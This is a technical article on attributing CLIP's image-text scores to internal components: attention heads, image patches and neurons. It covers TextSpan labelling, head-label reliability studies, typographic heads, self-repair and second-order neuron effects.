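# Attributing Vision-Language Model Predictions to Internal Components, and the Unexpected Cues This Reveals

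## How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that measure how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released the first models in 2021, and other groups have since built open versions such as OpenCLIP and close relatives such as SigLIP. Given a photograph and the phrase "a photo of a crane", CLIP returns a number that is higher when the match is better. People use this number to classify pictures, search image collections and grade the output of image generators. The part of CLIP that processes images also supplies the visual input for many systems that answer questions about pictures.

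The score alone does not show what in the image produced it. A high score for "crane" could come from a bird's long neck, a construction machine, or the word "crane" on a sign in the background. Component attribution splits the score into contributions from internal parts of the network, then identifies what each part responds to. The way CLIP computes the score makes this split possible.

### Two encoders and one cosine

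CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector with a fixed number of entries (768 in the mid-sized model ViT-L/14). Since both embeddings have the same number of entries, one can compare them directly. The score is their cosine similarity, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write in this form:

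score(image, text) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

Here x is the image embedding and t is the text embedding. The product x · t multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, while ‖x‖ and ‖t‖ are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The numerator is useful for attribution because it can be split into a sum. If x is the sum of two vectors a and b, then x · t equals a · t plus b · t, so anything that adds a piece to the image embedding also adds an identifiable piece to the score.

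Both encoders get their parameters from the same training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images together with the texts that accompanied them on the internet. Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the procedure computes the cosine between every image and every text, N² values in all, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the other N² − N combinations score low. For image n the loss is

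−log [ exp(c(n, n)/τ) / Σₘ exp(c(n, m)/τ) ]

where c(n, m) is the cosine between image n and text m, and τ is a "temperature" that sets how sharply small differences count. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images. SigLIP replaces this softmax, in which all the texts in the batch compete, with a sigmoid loss that treats each image-text pair independently, as *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) explains.

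No one labels the objects in the training images, and the loss does not distinguish the subject of a caption from whatever else tends to appear in the image. If texts about ducks mostly accompany images that contain water, water helps identify the right text, so training rewards an encoder that detects it.

CLIP's image and text embeddings share a space but occupy separate regions of it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, embedded photographs and captions from the MSCOCO collection. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between embeddings of the same kind and close to zero between images and texts. They conclude that image and text embeddings lie on two cones that do not overlap. *Cross the Gap* (2025) links this "modality gap" to the contrastive loss and notes that it widens as the temperature falls. The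 loss also includes no comparison between texts, so two captions with the same meaning can each be at the right distance from an image and still be far apart.

Because of this geometry, even good matches get modest scores. *CLIPScore* (2021), which turned the cosine into a metric for grading captions, reports no negative values on any of four test collections and multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores between zero and one. The raw values ran from roughly zero to 0.4, according to a footnote in that paper that *Faster Diffusion* (2023), an image-generation study, reproduces. A score of 0.23 can therefore be judged only against the scores of other texts for the same image.

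### Text prompts and linear classifiers

Text-prompted classification compares an image with one text per class. The user writes these texts, usually by putting each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {label}", and the text encoder turns each text into an embedding. The prediction is the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training and no labelled examples.

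The released models convert the cosines into probabilities by multiplying them by about 100 and applying a softmax. With two classes, a cosine lead of 0.03 becomes odds of e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, so a component that changes the difference between two prompts' cosines by a few hundredths can determine the answer.

The template also gives the text encoder a little context that a bare class name lacks. Radford and colleagues give the example of "crane". ImageNet, the standard test collection with 1,000 classes, contains both the bird and the construction machine, and the encoder cannot determine from the name alone which one the user means.

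The other way to use CLIP is without the text encoder. A linear classifier takes the image embedding x from a frozen encoder and computes a score w · x + b for each class, learning the weights w and the offset b from labelled examples. In effect, the weight vector w replaces the text embedding. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet with text prompts and 85.4% with a linear classifier, but the classifier brought no gain in robustness, meaning accuracy on test images from sources other than ImageNet's own. Part of the gain on ImageNet may have come from regularities peculiar to that dataset.

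Linear classifiers are still in everyday use. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* compares frozen encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, by fitting linear classifiers to separate genuine faces from photographs or masks held up to a camera. Attribution has to cover both scoring against text and scoring with a linear classifier, because the same image embedding can yield different answers for different reasons, depending on whether the direction it is scored against came from a sentence or a set of labels.

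### Inside the image encoder

CLIP comes with several kinds of image encoder. Most attribution work concerns the vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language networks in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The example here is ViT-L/14, where "L" stands for "Large" and 14 is the width of a patch in pixels.

The encoder first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 1,024 entries, called a token, and the encoder adds a learned position vector to record the patch's location. The encoder also appends one more token, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and starts from the same learned values for every image. The encoder uses this token to gather information for the final embedding.

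All 257 tokens then pass through 24 layers, each with two blocks:

- The attention block has 16 heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token in the sequence, with weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of linearly transformed tokens. Heads are the only route by which information moves from one position to another, including from the patches to the class token.
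- The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It contains 4,096 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the token's entries, puts the result through a non-linear function, and adds its own fixed direction to the output in proportion to the result.

Neither block overwrites the token. It adds to it:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the class token equals its starting value plus the outputs of every attention and MLP block. LN (LayerNorm) shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset.

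*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) describes the final steps from the class token to the score. The encoder applies LayerNorm once more to the class token from the last layer, then multiplies it by a projection matrix that maps its 1,024 entries to the 768 of the shared space. The result is x, and the score is the cosine similarity between x and t.

Here, a component is any internal part of a model whose contribution to an embedding we can isolate. In ViT-L/14, these include the 384 attention heads and 98,304 neurons across its 24 layers. Each of the 256 image patches also counts as a component, because a head's output is a sum over positions. Researchers can define additional components with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few learned directions.

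Two features of the architecture make it harder to divide the score among components. First, LayerNorm and the division by ‖x‖ both depend on the whole vector, so changing one component slightly rescales the contributions of all the others. Second, an early component can affect the score indirectly by changing the inputs to later heads and neurons. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they handle these two complications.

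Some models that generate text also use these encoders as their front end. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, in which a learned matrix converts the patch outputs of CLIP's ViT-L/14 into vectors like those a language model uses for words. The language model then processes them along with the user's question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this design as a minimal template consisting of a strong frozen encoder, a shallow projector and a conversational language model. Later systems change some of these parts. LLaVA-1.5 keeps CLIP but uses a two-layer projector, and LLaVA-Video switches to SigLIP, as *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) reports.

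LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder or the cosine score, so explaining the score does not automatically explain LLaVA's answers. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how closely these two uses of a vision encoder are related. They tested all 210 combinations of 70 vision encoders and three small language models. A linear classifier's performance on an encoder's embeddings only moderately predicted the combined model's performance, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59.

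### From heatmaps to components

Heatmaps, the older and more familiar kind of explanation, colour the regions of an image by how much they mattered to the output. If a heatmap for "waterbird" highlights the bird, that rules out the lake as the main support, but it doesn't show whether the bird's outline, colour or feather texture raised the score, because all of these occupy the same pixels. Gandelsman and colleagues point out more generally that heatmaps do not show how properties without a location of their own, such as an object's size or shape, affect the output.

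Component attribution measures how much an internal component added to the score for a given image and text, and identifies what that component encodes. Researchers usually work out what a component encodes by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and finding a description that fits them. Dreyer and colleagues argue that earlier work with sparse autoencoders concentrated on what components encode and neglected how they drive predictions. An explanation needs both, because a component that responds reliably to snow may contribute nothing to the score for "spoon", and a large contribution explains little until someone has worked out what activates the component.

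An unexpected cue is a feature that a prediction relies on but that a person would not expect from the label. For example, a construction machine that raises the score for "crane" is an unexpected cue if the user meant the bird. A spurious cue is an unexpected cue that tends to occur with the right answer in the data but does not make that answer right. Water behind a duck is the usual example, since most photographs of ducks contain water but a duck on a lawn is still a duck. The construction machine is not a spurious cue, because "crane" is a correct name for it and the problem is that the prompt is ambiguous.

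A classifier built from text prompts needs no labelled training set, so it cannot pick up quirks from one. However, Radford and colleagues caution in a footnote that it can still exploit spurious correlations that its pre-training data share with the test data.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how a spurious cue can cause an error and how to test for it. The setting comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. In the example, a waterbird stands on land, and the classifier chooses between the prompts "waterbird" and "landbird". For simplicity, the image embedding has only two components, one that encodes the bird's shape and one that encodes the background.

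| Prompt | Shape | Background | Total | Background at its average | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "waterbird" | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| "landbird" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The model wrongly chooses "landbird", which scores 0.23 against 0.20 for "waterbird". At a scale of 100, it would give this wrong answer a probability of about 95%. Comparing the rows shows why. Shape favours "waterbird" by 0.04, but the background favours "landbird" by 0.07. The background also adds 0.06 to the score for the correct prompt, so someone who looked only at that prompt would conclude that the background helps.

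The last two columns show a mean-ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many images, removing the information specific to this image. In the example, the average adds 0.09 to each prompt's total. The totals become 0.23 and 0.19, and the correct label, "waterbird", wins because the shape component favours it. In a real model, the average output would rarely favour two prompts exactly equally. An average is preferable to zero because many components add some constant amount whatever the image, and setting them to zero would remove that constant as well. Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean-ablation to a real model's location-encoding attention heads on Waterbirds, and accuracy on the hardest group of images rose.

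The example holds the length of the image embedding, ‖x‖, fixed, but a new background component would change it. Both totals would be divided by the same new length, so "waterbird" would still score higher, though by a margin other than 0.04. If the ablation takes place before the final LayerNorm, the LayerNorm's scale also changes. This changes the weight of its learned offset relative to the rest of the embedding, which could change the prediction when the scores are close.

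## Splitting the image embedding by layer, attention head and image patch

The two components of the waterbird embedding were assumed for the invented example. A real vision transformer's embedding has components because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, which makes the final embedding a sum. Gandelsman and colleagues showed in 2023 how to write out the terms of this sum. Later papers on attributing CLIP's predictions to attention heads build on their decomposition or dispute it.

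### The embedding as a sum

Leave the final LayerNorm aside for a moment. Let a(l) be the vector that the attention block of layer l adds to the class token, and m(l) the vector that the MLP block adds. With z(0) as the class token's starting value and P as the projection matrix, the image embedding is this sum:

x = P z(0) + Σₗ P a(l) + Σₗ P m(l)

Because P is linear, projecting the sum gives the same result as projecting each output and adding the results. Each projected output is a vector in the same space as the text embeddings.

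The attention outputs split further, because each head's output is itself a weighted sum over tokens. Let W(l,h) be the matrix that combines the value and output weights of head h in layer l, and α(i,l,h) the attention weight from the class token to token i. Then:

a(l) = Σₕ Σᵢ α(i,l,h) W(l,h) zᵢ(l−1)

Here zᵢ(l−1) is token i as it enters layer l. Applying P to a single term gives the basic unit of the decomposition:

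c(i,l,h) = α(i,l,h) P W(l,h) zᵢ(l−1)

ViT-L/14 has 257 tokens, 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, so it produces 98,688 of these vectors for every image. The dot product of c(i,l,h) with a text embedding t is the amount that token i adds to the numerator of the score through head h in layer l. Summing the vectors over all tokens gives one contribution per head, and summing them over all layers and heads gives one per image patch.

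The sum is exact, but it treats the attention weights for this image as fixed. A softmax computes those weights from all the tokens together, so removing one patch would shift attention to the others. The terms therefore account for the score the model has already computed, and finding the score for a changed image requires running the model on that image.

The final LayerNorm needs one correction. For a class token z whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation s, it computes

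LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ)/s + β = (γ/s) ⊙ z − (μγ/s − β)

where γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies matching entries (the small constant that prevents division by zero is left out). Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and s as the model processes the image. They absorb the factor γ/s into P, which gives every image its own projection matrix, and divide the remaining constant equally among the c(i,l,h). The equal division is a convention. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one could just as well charge each component with its own share of μ. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, do something close to this: they centre each head's output weights so that the head's output always has a mean of zero.

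The other LayerNorms, at the entrance to each block, need no correction because they change the block's input, and the block's output already reflects that change.

### Where the direct effect sits

Each term in the sum measures a component's direct effect on the final embedding, excluding any effect it has through later layers. If an early head detects fur and a late head uses that information to write something close to "dog" into the class token, the decomposition attributes the whole contribution to the late head.

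Gandelsman and colleagues looked for the layers with large direct effects by replacing terms of the sum with their averages over ImageNet's validation images (mean-ablation). They left the input to all later layers unchanged and measured the accuracy of text-prompted classification. They tested three OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs.

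| Model | Original accuracy | All MLPs averaged out | Class token's attention to itself averaged out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Averaging out every MLP at once lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Averaging out the terms from the class token's attention to itself lowered it by about one point, so the patch analysis can ignore them. The researchers also averaged out more and more of the attention blocks, starting at the first layer. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply. In ViT-L/14, this narrows the search from 384 heads to 64.

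The experiment shows that almost everything added directly to the embedding comes from the late heads, so describing those heads describes most of the sum. It does not show that the MLPs or the early layers are dispensable, because later heads still receive their outputs during the ablation. Single neurons influence the embedding mainly through this indirect route.

### Labelling heads with TextSpan

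A head's contribution is a vector in the image-text space, so one can compare it with the embedding of any sentence. The difficulty lies in choosing the sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, looks for a short list of texts that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in a head's output from image to image. It treats each head separately:

1. Run K images through the model and stack the head's K contributions as the rows of a matrix C. Embed all the candidate texts as the rows of a matrix R, and project each one onto the space that the head's outputs span.
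2. Take the dot product of every text with every contribution, which gives each text K numbers, one per image.
3. Pick the text whose numbers have the highest variance.
4. Remove the direction r of that text from every contribution, replacing each row c of C with c − (c · r / ‖r‖²) r, and remove it from every remaining text in the same way.
5. Repeat from the second step until the list has the desired length.

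The algorithm uses variance because a head that adds the same vector to every image does not help distinguish them, even if that vector closely matches a sentence. The subtraction keeps near-synonyms from filling the list. Once "Image with a red color" is on it, a sentence about scarlet explains little of the remaining variance. The procedure resembles principal component analysis, except that each axis must be the direction of a text description. This restriction rules out a closed-form solution, so TextSpan searches greedily.

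The candidate pool held 3,498 sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general descriptions of images, then for more examples of patterns they had found in the initial result, such as colours and letters. A property can become a label only if a sentence in the pool describes it, and it has more chances to be selected in a round if many sentences do.

As a check, they replaced the contribution of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto 60 chosen text directions, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. This is less impressive than it looks, because 60 independent directions nearly fill the space of a head's outputs whatever their texts mean. Gentile and colleagues give the rank of each head's value-output matrix in ViT-L/14 as 64, so the outputs vary in only about 64 dimensions. The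 comparisons with other pools are more informative. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than both common English words and random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60. A pool of 28,767 sentences written for the ImageNet classes did better still with short lists and about equally well with 60.

The top descriptions of some heads share an obvious theme. The table lists some of these heads in ViT-L/14, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23.

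| Head | Theme | Some of its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "Image with a red color"; "A charcoal gray color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "The number fifteen"; "Image with six subjects" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Picture taken in Cyprus"; "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V"; "A photo with the letter D" |
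| Layer 21, head 6 | None apparent | "Urban street fashion"; "Serene countryside sunrise"; "Photo taken in the Italian pizzerias" |

Image searches support the clearer labels. When Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by how well a head's contribution matched its top description, the highest-ranked images fitted that description. They also ranked images by how similar one head's contribution was to its contribution for a starting photograph. For the same photograph, a colour head returned pictures with black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned pictures with two objects.

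Many heads have no clear role. The top five descriptions for layer 23, head 11 include the letters N and J, but also "A fin" and "Unusual angle". The list for layer 20, head 3 includes "Image snapped in Spain", "A breeze" and a garbled entry from the pool, "Intrica wood carvingte". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may encode no coherent property, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that the head may have a role only in combination with others. TextSpan cannot distinguish between these explanations because it returns a full list for every head, even one whose output matches nothing a person would name.

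### Patch heatmaps

Summing c(i,l,h) over layers and heads instead of tokens gives each patch's contribution to the image embedding. The dot product of this contribution with a text embedding is a single number per patch, and for ViT-L/14 these numbers form a 16 × 16 heatmap. Subtracting one text's heatmap from another's shows which regions contribute more to the image's similarity with one text than with the other.

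Gandelsman and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had outlined the main object. They made a heatmap for the correct class, subtracted the average heatmap over all classes to remove constant offsets, and applied a threshold to separate the object from the background. This labelled 75.21% of pixels correctly, and the mean overlap between predicted and true regions (their intersection divided by their union) was 54.50%. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method based on gradients, scored 70.27% and 44.50% on these measures, and a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf designed for transformers scored 69.21% and 47.47%. The decomposition also had a higher mean average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold, than Chefer and colleagues' method (81.61% against 78.29%).

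High scores on this test show that the heatmap falls on the object. They are weaker evidence that the heatmap shows what the prediction depends on, because any method that locates objects will score well. If a model recognised ducks by the water around them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the water and score badly.

A patch's contribution also reflects more than the pixels inside the patch, because earlier layers have mixed information from other positions into token i by the time it reaches a late head. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) defines token contributions in terms of the tokens at the input of a given component, not the input image. The heatmaps still line up with visible objects, so late tokens evidently retain much of the information from their own location, but part of a bright patch's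 value could come from elsewhere in the image.

Keeping heads and patches separate gives a heatmap for a single head and a single description. For example, head 13 in layer 22 is a location head. For a photograph taken in Paris, its strongest description was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to that description's direction. A heatmap for the whole score would have highlighted the tower without showing that it served as a location cue in this head.

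### Vision transformers other than CLIP

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, and many have a more complicated architecture than CLIP's. Balasubramanian and colleagues dealt with these two problems separately. To avoid deriving the terms of the sum by hand for each new architecture, they wrote a procedure that starts at the final embedding and works backwards through the record of operations that produced it. The procedure splits every linear operation into its parts and stops at the first non-linear one.

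To attach text, they trained a linear map fᵢ for each component that carries its contribution cᵢ into CLIP's space. Training minimises

1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), x) + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

where x is CLIP's embedding of the same image and I is the identity matrix. The first part makes the mapped contributions add up to something that points the same way as CLIP's embedding. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths, so a component whose output varies mainly with shape should still do so after the mapping.

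Translating components into CLIP's space loses a good deal of information. DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, has its own vector for each class, so the researchers labeled its components directly with TextSpan and compared the results with labels obtained through CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of each component's top ten labels matched exactly, and only 8% did when all components shared a single map. These figures count approximate matches, such as one piece of furniture in place of another, as failures, but exact descriptions of components in such models still deserve caution.

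How much the direct effects are concentrated in the last few layers also depends on the model. Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out layers one by one, starting from the last. ImageNet accuracy quickly fell to zero for CLIP and for DINOv2, which is trained without labels on a different image collection. For four models trained on ImageNet itself (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), accuracy fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were averaged out. MaxViT lost little accuracy without its last four layers. Many layers of these models contain useful information about ImageNet classes, so an analysis restricted to four layers would miss much of it.

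Components also often encoded several features each, and often shared a feature with other components. In Swin and MaxViT, individual components did not respond strongly to any feature, but combinations of them did. The researchers therefore replaced fixed labels with a score for every pair of component and feature. To score components for "location", they embedded texts such as "beach", "forest" and "city", then projected both the component's contribution and the full embedding onto the space those texts span. The score is the correlation between the two projections across images. Rankings of components by this score agreed fairly well with rankings based on CLIP's own text similarities, with average rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.85 depending on the model. Some of this agreement is expected, since both rankings measure how closely a component tracks the full embedding.

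*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) labels attention heads in text-generating models with a related greedy search that takes its candidate labels from the model's output vocabulary.

### How well the head labels hold up

TextSpan returns a list of sentences for each head, and someone then has to name what they have in common. Gandelsman and colleagues did this by hand. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) labelled five heads themselves, gave these to ChatGPT as examples, and had it label the remaining heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. Their entanglement score is the mean frequency with which heads share a label, so it is zero if no two heads do. They also counted by hand the heads for which at least three sentences fit the label.

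In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) judged descriptions more strictly. Each head had five descriptions, and a description counted as fitting only if GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all judged that it fit. One of the researchers checked 100 descriptions from three of the models and mostly agreed with the automatic judges (Cohen's kappa above 0.8). The table compares the results. Its fourth column adds up the shares the researchers report for heads with three, four or five fitting descriptions.

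| Model and training data | Entanglement | At least three fit, judged by hand | At least three of five fit, language-model judges | All five fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.520 | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 0.541 | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
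| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 0.343 | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

Larger models have lower entanglement scores, which suggests that their heads have more distinct roles. But the score also depends on how specific ChatGPT's labels are. It rises if ChatGPT labels two heads "locations", but not if it labels one "cities" and the other "landscapes".

The two counts of fitting descriptions are harder to reconcile. For ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, the share of heads with at least three fitting descriptions rises from 16.6% in the first study to 77.1% in the second. The models also rank differently, with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 second best in the first count and second worst in the second. Since both studies start from TextSpan's output, much of the difference probably comes from how ChatGPT worded the labels and who judged the fit. A figure for how many heads are "interpretable" therefore means little unless the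 labelling procedure is also given. Under the strictest criterion, 21 of the 64 late heads qualify in the best model. Layer 21, head 6, which has no apparent theme in the earlier table, received the label "Professions" with at most one fitting description.

A label can fit a head's descriptions without predicting what the head does. To test whether labels predict function, Madasu, Lal and Howard set the attention weights of selected heads to zero, which removes the heads' indirect effects as well as their direct ones. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, switching off the heads with five fitting descriptions lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 68.22% to 51.70%. Switching off the heads with one or none lowered it only to 65.38%. Because the first group has ten heads and the second about four, a fairer comparison is with ten randomly chosen heads, and removing those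 also lowered accuracy much less. The pattern has exceptions, and heads without a nameable theme can still matter. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, removing the poorly labelled heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.82% to 75.38%, while removing the well-labelled heads lowered it only to 78.91%, even though there are fewer poorly labelled heads.

Tests of specific labels are more informative. Removing only the location heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reduced its accuracy at naming the country in a photograph from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The Waterbirds result for location heads is consistent with this, so "location" is one of the better-supported labels.

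A head's label does not show whether the head helps the model perform better. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports an experiment that switched off the 144 heads in a ViT-B model one at a time and measured how well the model matched images with texts. Some removals improved the results, raising mean recall by up to 1.2%.

*DeAR* (2026), a method for adapting CLIP-like models to new tasks, uses TextSpan but does not assign a single role to every head. It sorts each head's descriptions into five categories (colour, shape, texture, object and location) and computes the entropy of the resulting proportions. If all the descriptions fall into one category, the entropy is zero and the head counts as specialised. Heads with intermediate entropy count as mixed.

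Gentile and colleagues object that TextSpan's labels depend on the images used to collect the head outputs, and that one list per head is too coarse. Their method, SITH, works from the weights instead. It uses singular value decomposition to factorise the matrix W(l,h) into up to 64 pairs of directions. The head reads one direction in each pair from the residual stream and writes the other back, and a number gives the strength of the connection between them. SITH then describes each writing direction as a weighted combination of a few concepts, chosen to reconstruct the direction and to resemble one another.

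Both studies analysed the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, so their labels can be compared head by head. TextSpan's descriptions for layer 22, head 7 cover winter, spring, autumn and summer. The head's strongest writing direction in SITH is specifically about winter, with concepts such as "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For layer 20, head 4, TextSpan lists pairs, trios and groups of five, and SITH's strongest direction is about pairs ("comedy duos", "two girls"). In layer 21, head 11, the location head from the earlier table, the fourth-strongest direction combines "surf culture" with "southern california". Because TextSpan uses the heads' outputs and SITH uses their weights, their agreement makes it less likely that these themes are artefacts of the image set. The comparison also shows how much a head-level label leaves out, since a "season" head can contribute evidence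 for or against winter.

SITH analyses a head's weights, which determine what the head can write, but what it writes for a given image also depends on the tokens and the attention pattern. SITH also needs some image data, because it uses the average embedding of a large image collection to correct for the gap between image and text embeddings. Gentile and colleagues had a vision-language model judge whether the best-matching images fitted the labels, and found TextSpan's labels coarser and less complete than SITH's. Part of SITH's advantage comes from labelling single directions, which are easier to describe than whole heads.

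Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found evidence for the letter heads without using text labels. They trained a separate dictionary of sparse directions for each head and looked at the images that activate each direction. These images resemble one another if the direction encodes an object, but if it encodes writing, they have little in common except the text in them, so their average similarity is low. They also pasted words into images and measured how much of each direction's activation came from the patches with the words. To confirm the selection, they shifted the selected heads' attention away from the image patches. This improved accuracy on pictures with misleading writing by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and reduced it by at most 1% on ordinary images. The procedure classifies only the most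 extreme heads in each layer as text-reading and leaves the ones in between unlabeled.

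## Tracing single neurons through later attention heads

The head decomposition attributes nearly all of the embedding's variation to attention heads in the last few layers. Those heads can only pass on information already in the tokens, and much of it comes from MLP neurons in earlier layers. A neuron looks easier to label than a head because it adds a single fixed direction to a token, in proportion to its activation. But it is hard to measure how much that addition affects the final score.

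### Two measurements that miss most of the effect

The simplest measurement is the neuron's direct effect, which is its activation on the class token multiplied by its projected output direction. This measurement is uninformative for CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing the direct effect of every MLP with its average across images barely lowers accuracy, so the direct effects are nearly constant and cannot account for differences in how the model treats two images. The direct effect also leaves out whatever the neuron adds to the patch tokens, which can reach the class token only through a later head.

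Another way to measure a neuron's effect is to replace its activations with their averages, run the rest of the model again and see how the embedding changes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, call this the indirect effect. It includes every path from the neuron to the output, but it tends to be small for any single neuron. They say this is because many neurons encode the same concept, so the others still supply it, and because later components can compensate for the loss by changing their own outputs, which researchers call self-repair.

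The evidence for self-repair comes mainly from language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time while it completed factual statements. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the predicted word's lost score. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the predicted word's score, also helped by lowering it less.

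*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Some self-repair comes from normalisation, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream. The final LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

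Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, agree that later components respond to a removal, but dispute that it activates a new compensating mechanism. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and varied the strength of the main true-or-false signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 directions downstream of the signal, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those opposed it. On this account, a "counterweight" already cancels part of the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal also removes that cancellation.

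The distinction affects what one should call a neuron's contribution. If a neuron adds 1.0 to a score and another component that depends on it subtracts 0.7, deleting the neuron lowers the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. The contribution is 1.0 if it means the amount the neuron adds directly, or 0.3 if it means the drop in score when the neuron is deleted.

Removing components one at a time can also be misleading in vision models. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks from an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer. Removing all blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Blocks are far larger than neurons, but the result shows that a group of components can matter much more than their individual removals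 suggest.

### The second-order effect

Gandelsman and colleagues instead count only the paths that run from a neuron through a later attention head and then straight to the output. The neuron's contribution through these paths is called its second-order effect, and it can be derived from the formula for heads.

Take a neuron in layer l with activation p(i) on token i and fixed output direction w. It adds p(i) w to that token. A head h in a later layer l′ multiplies whatever it finds in token i by the attention weight α(i,l′,h) and the matrix W(l′,h), and P projects the result into the image-text space. Since the token is a sum, the neuron's part of it goes through the same steps. Adding up over all later layers, heads and tokens gives

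φ = Σₗ′ Σₕ Σᵢ [p(i) α(i,l′,h)] · [P W(l′,h) w]

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. It is large when the neuron is strongly active on a token that the class token attends to. The second bracket is a vector that depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every image.

ViT-B/32, the model used for most of the results, has layers numbered 0 to 11, so a neuron in layer 9 has two attention layers after it. Each has 12 heads, and there are 50 tokens (49 image patches and the class token), so the sum has 1,200 terms. Summing over tokens first leaves 24 fixed vectors, one per head, each multiplied by a single number that depends on the image.

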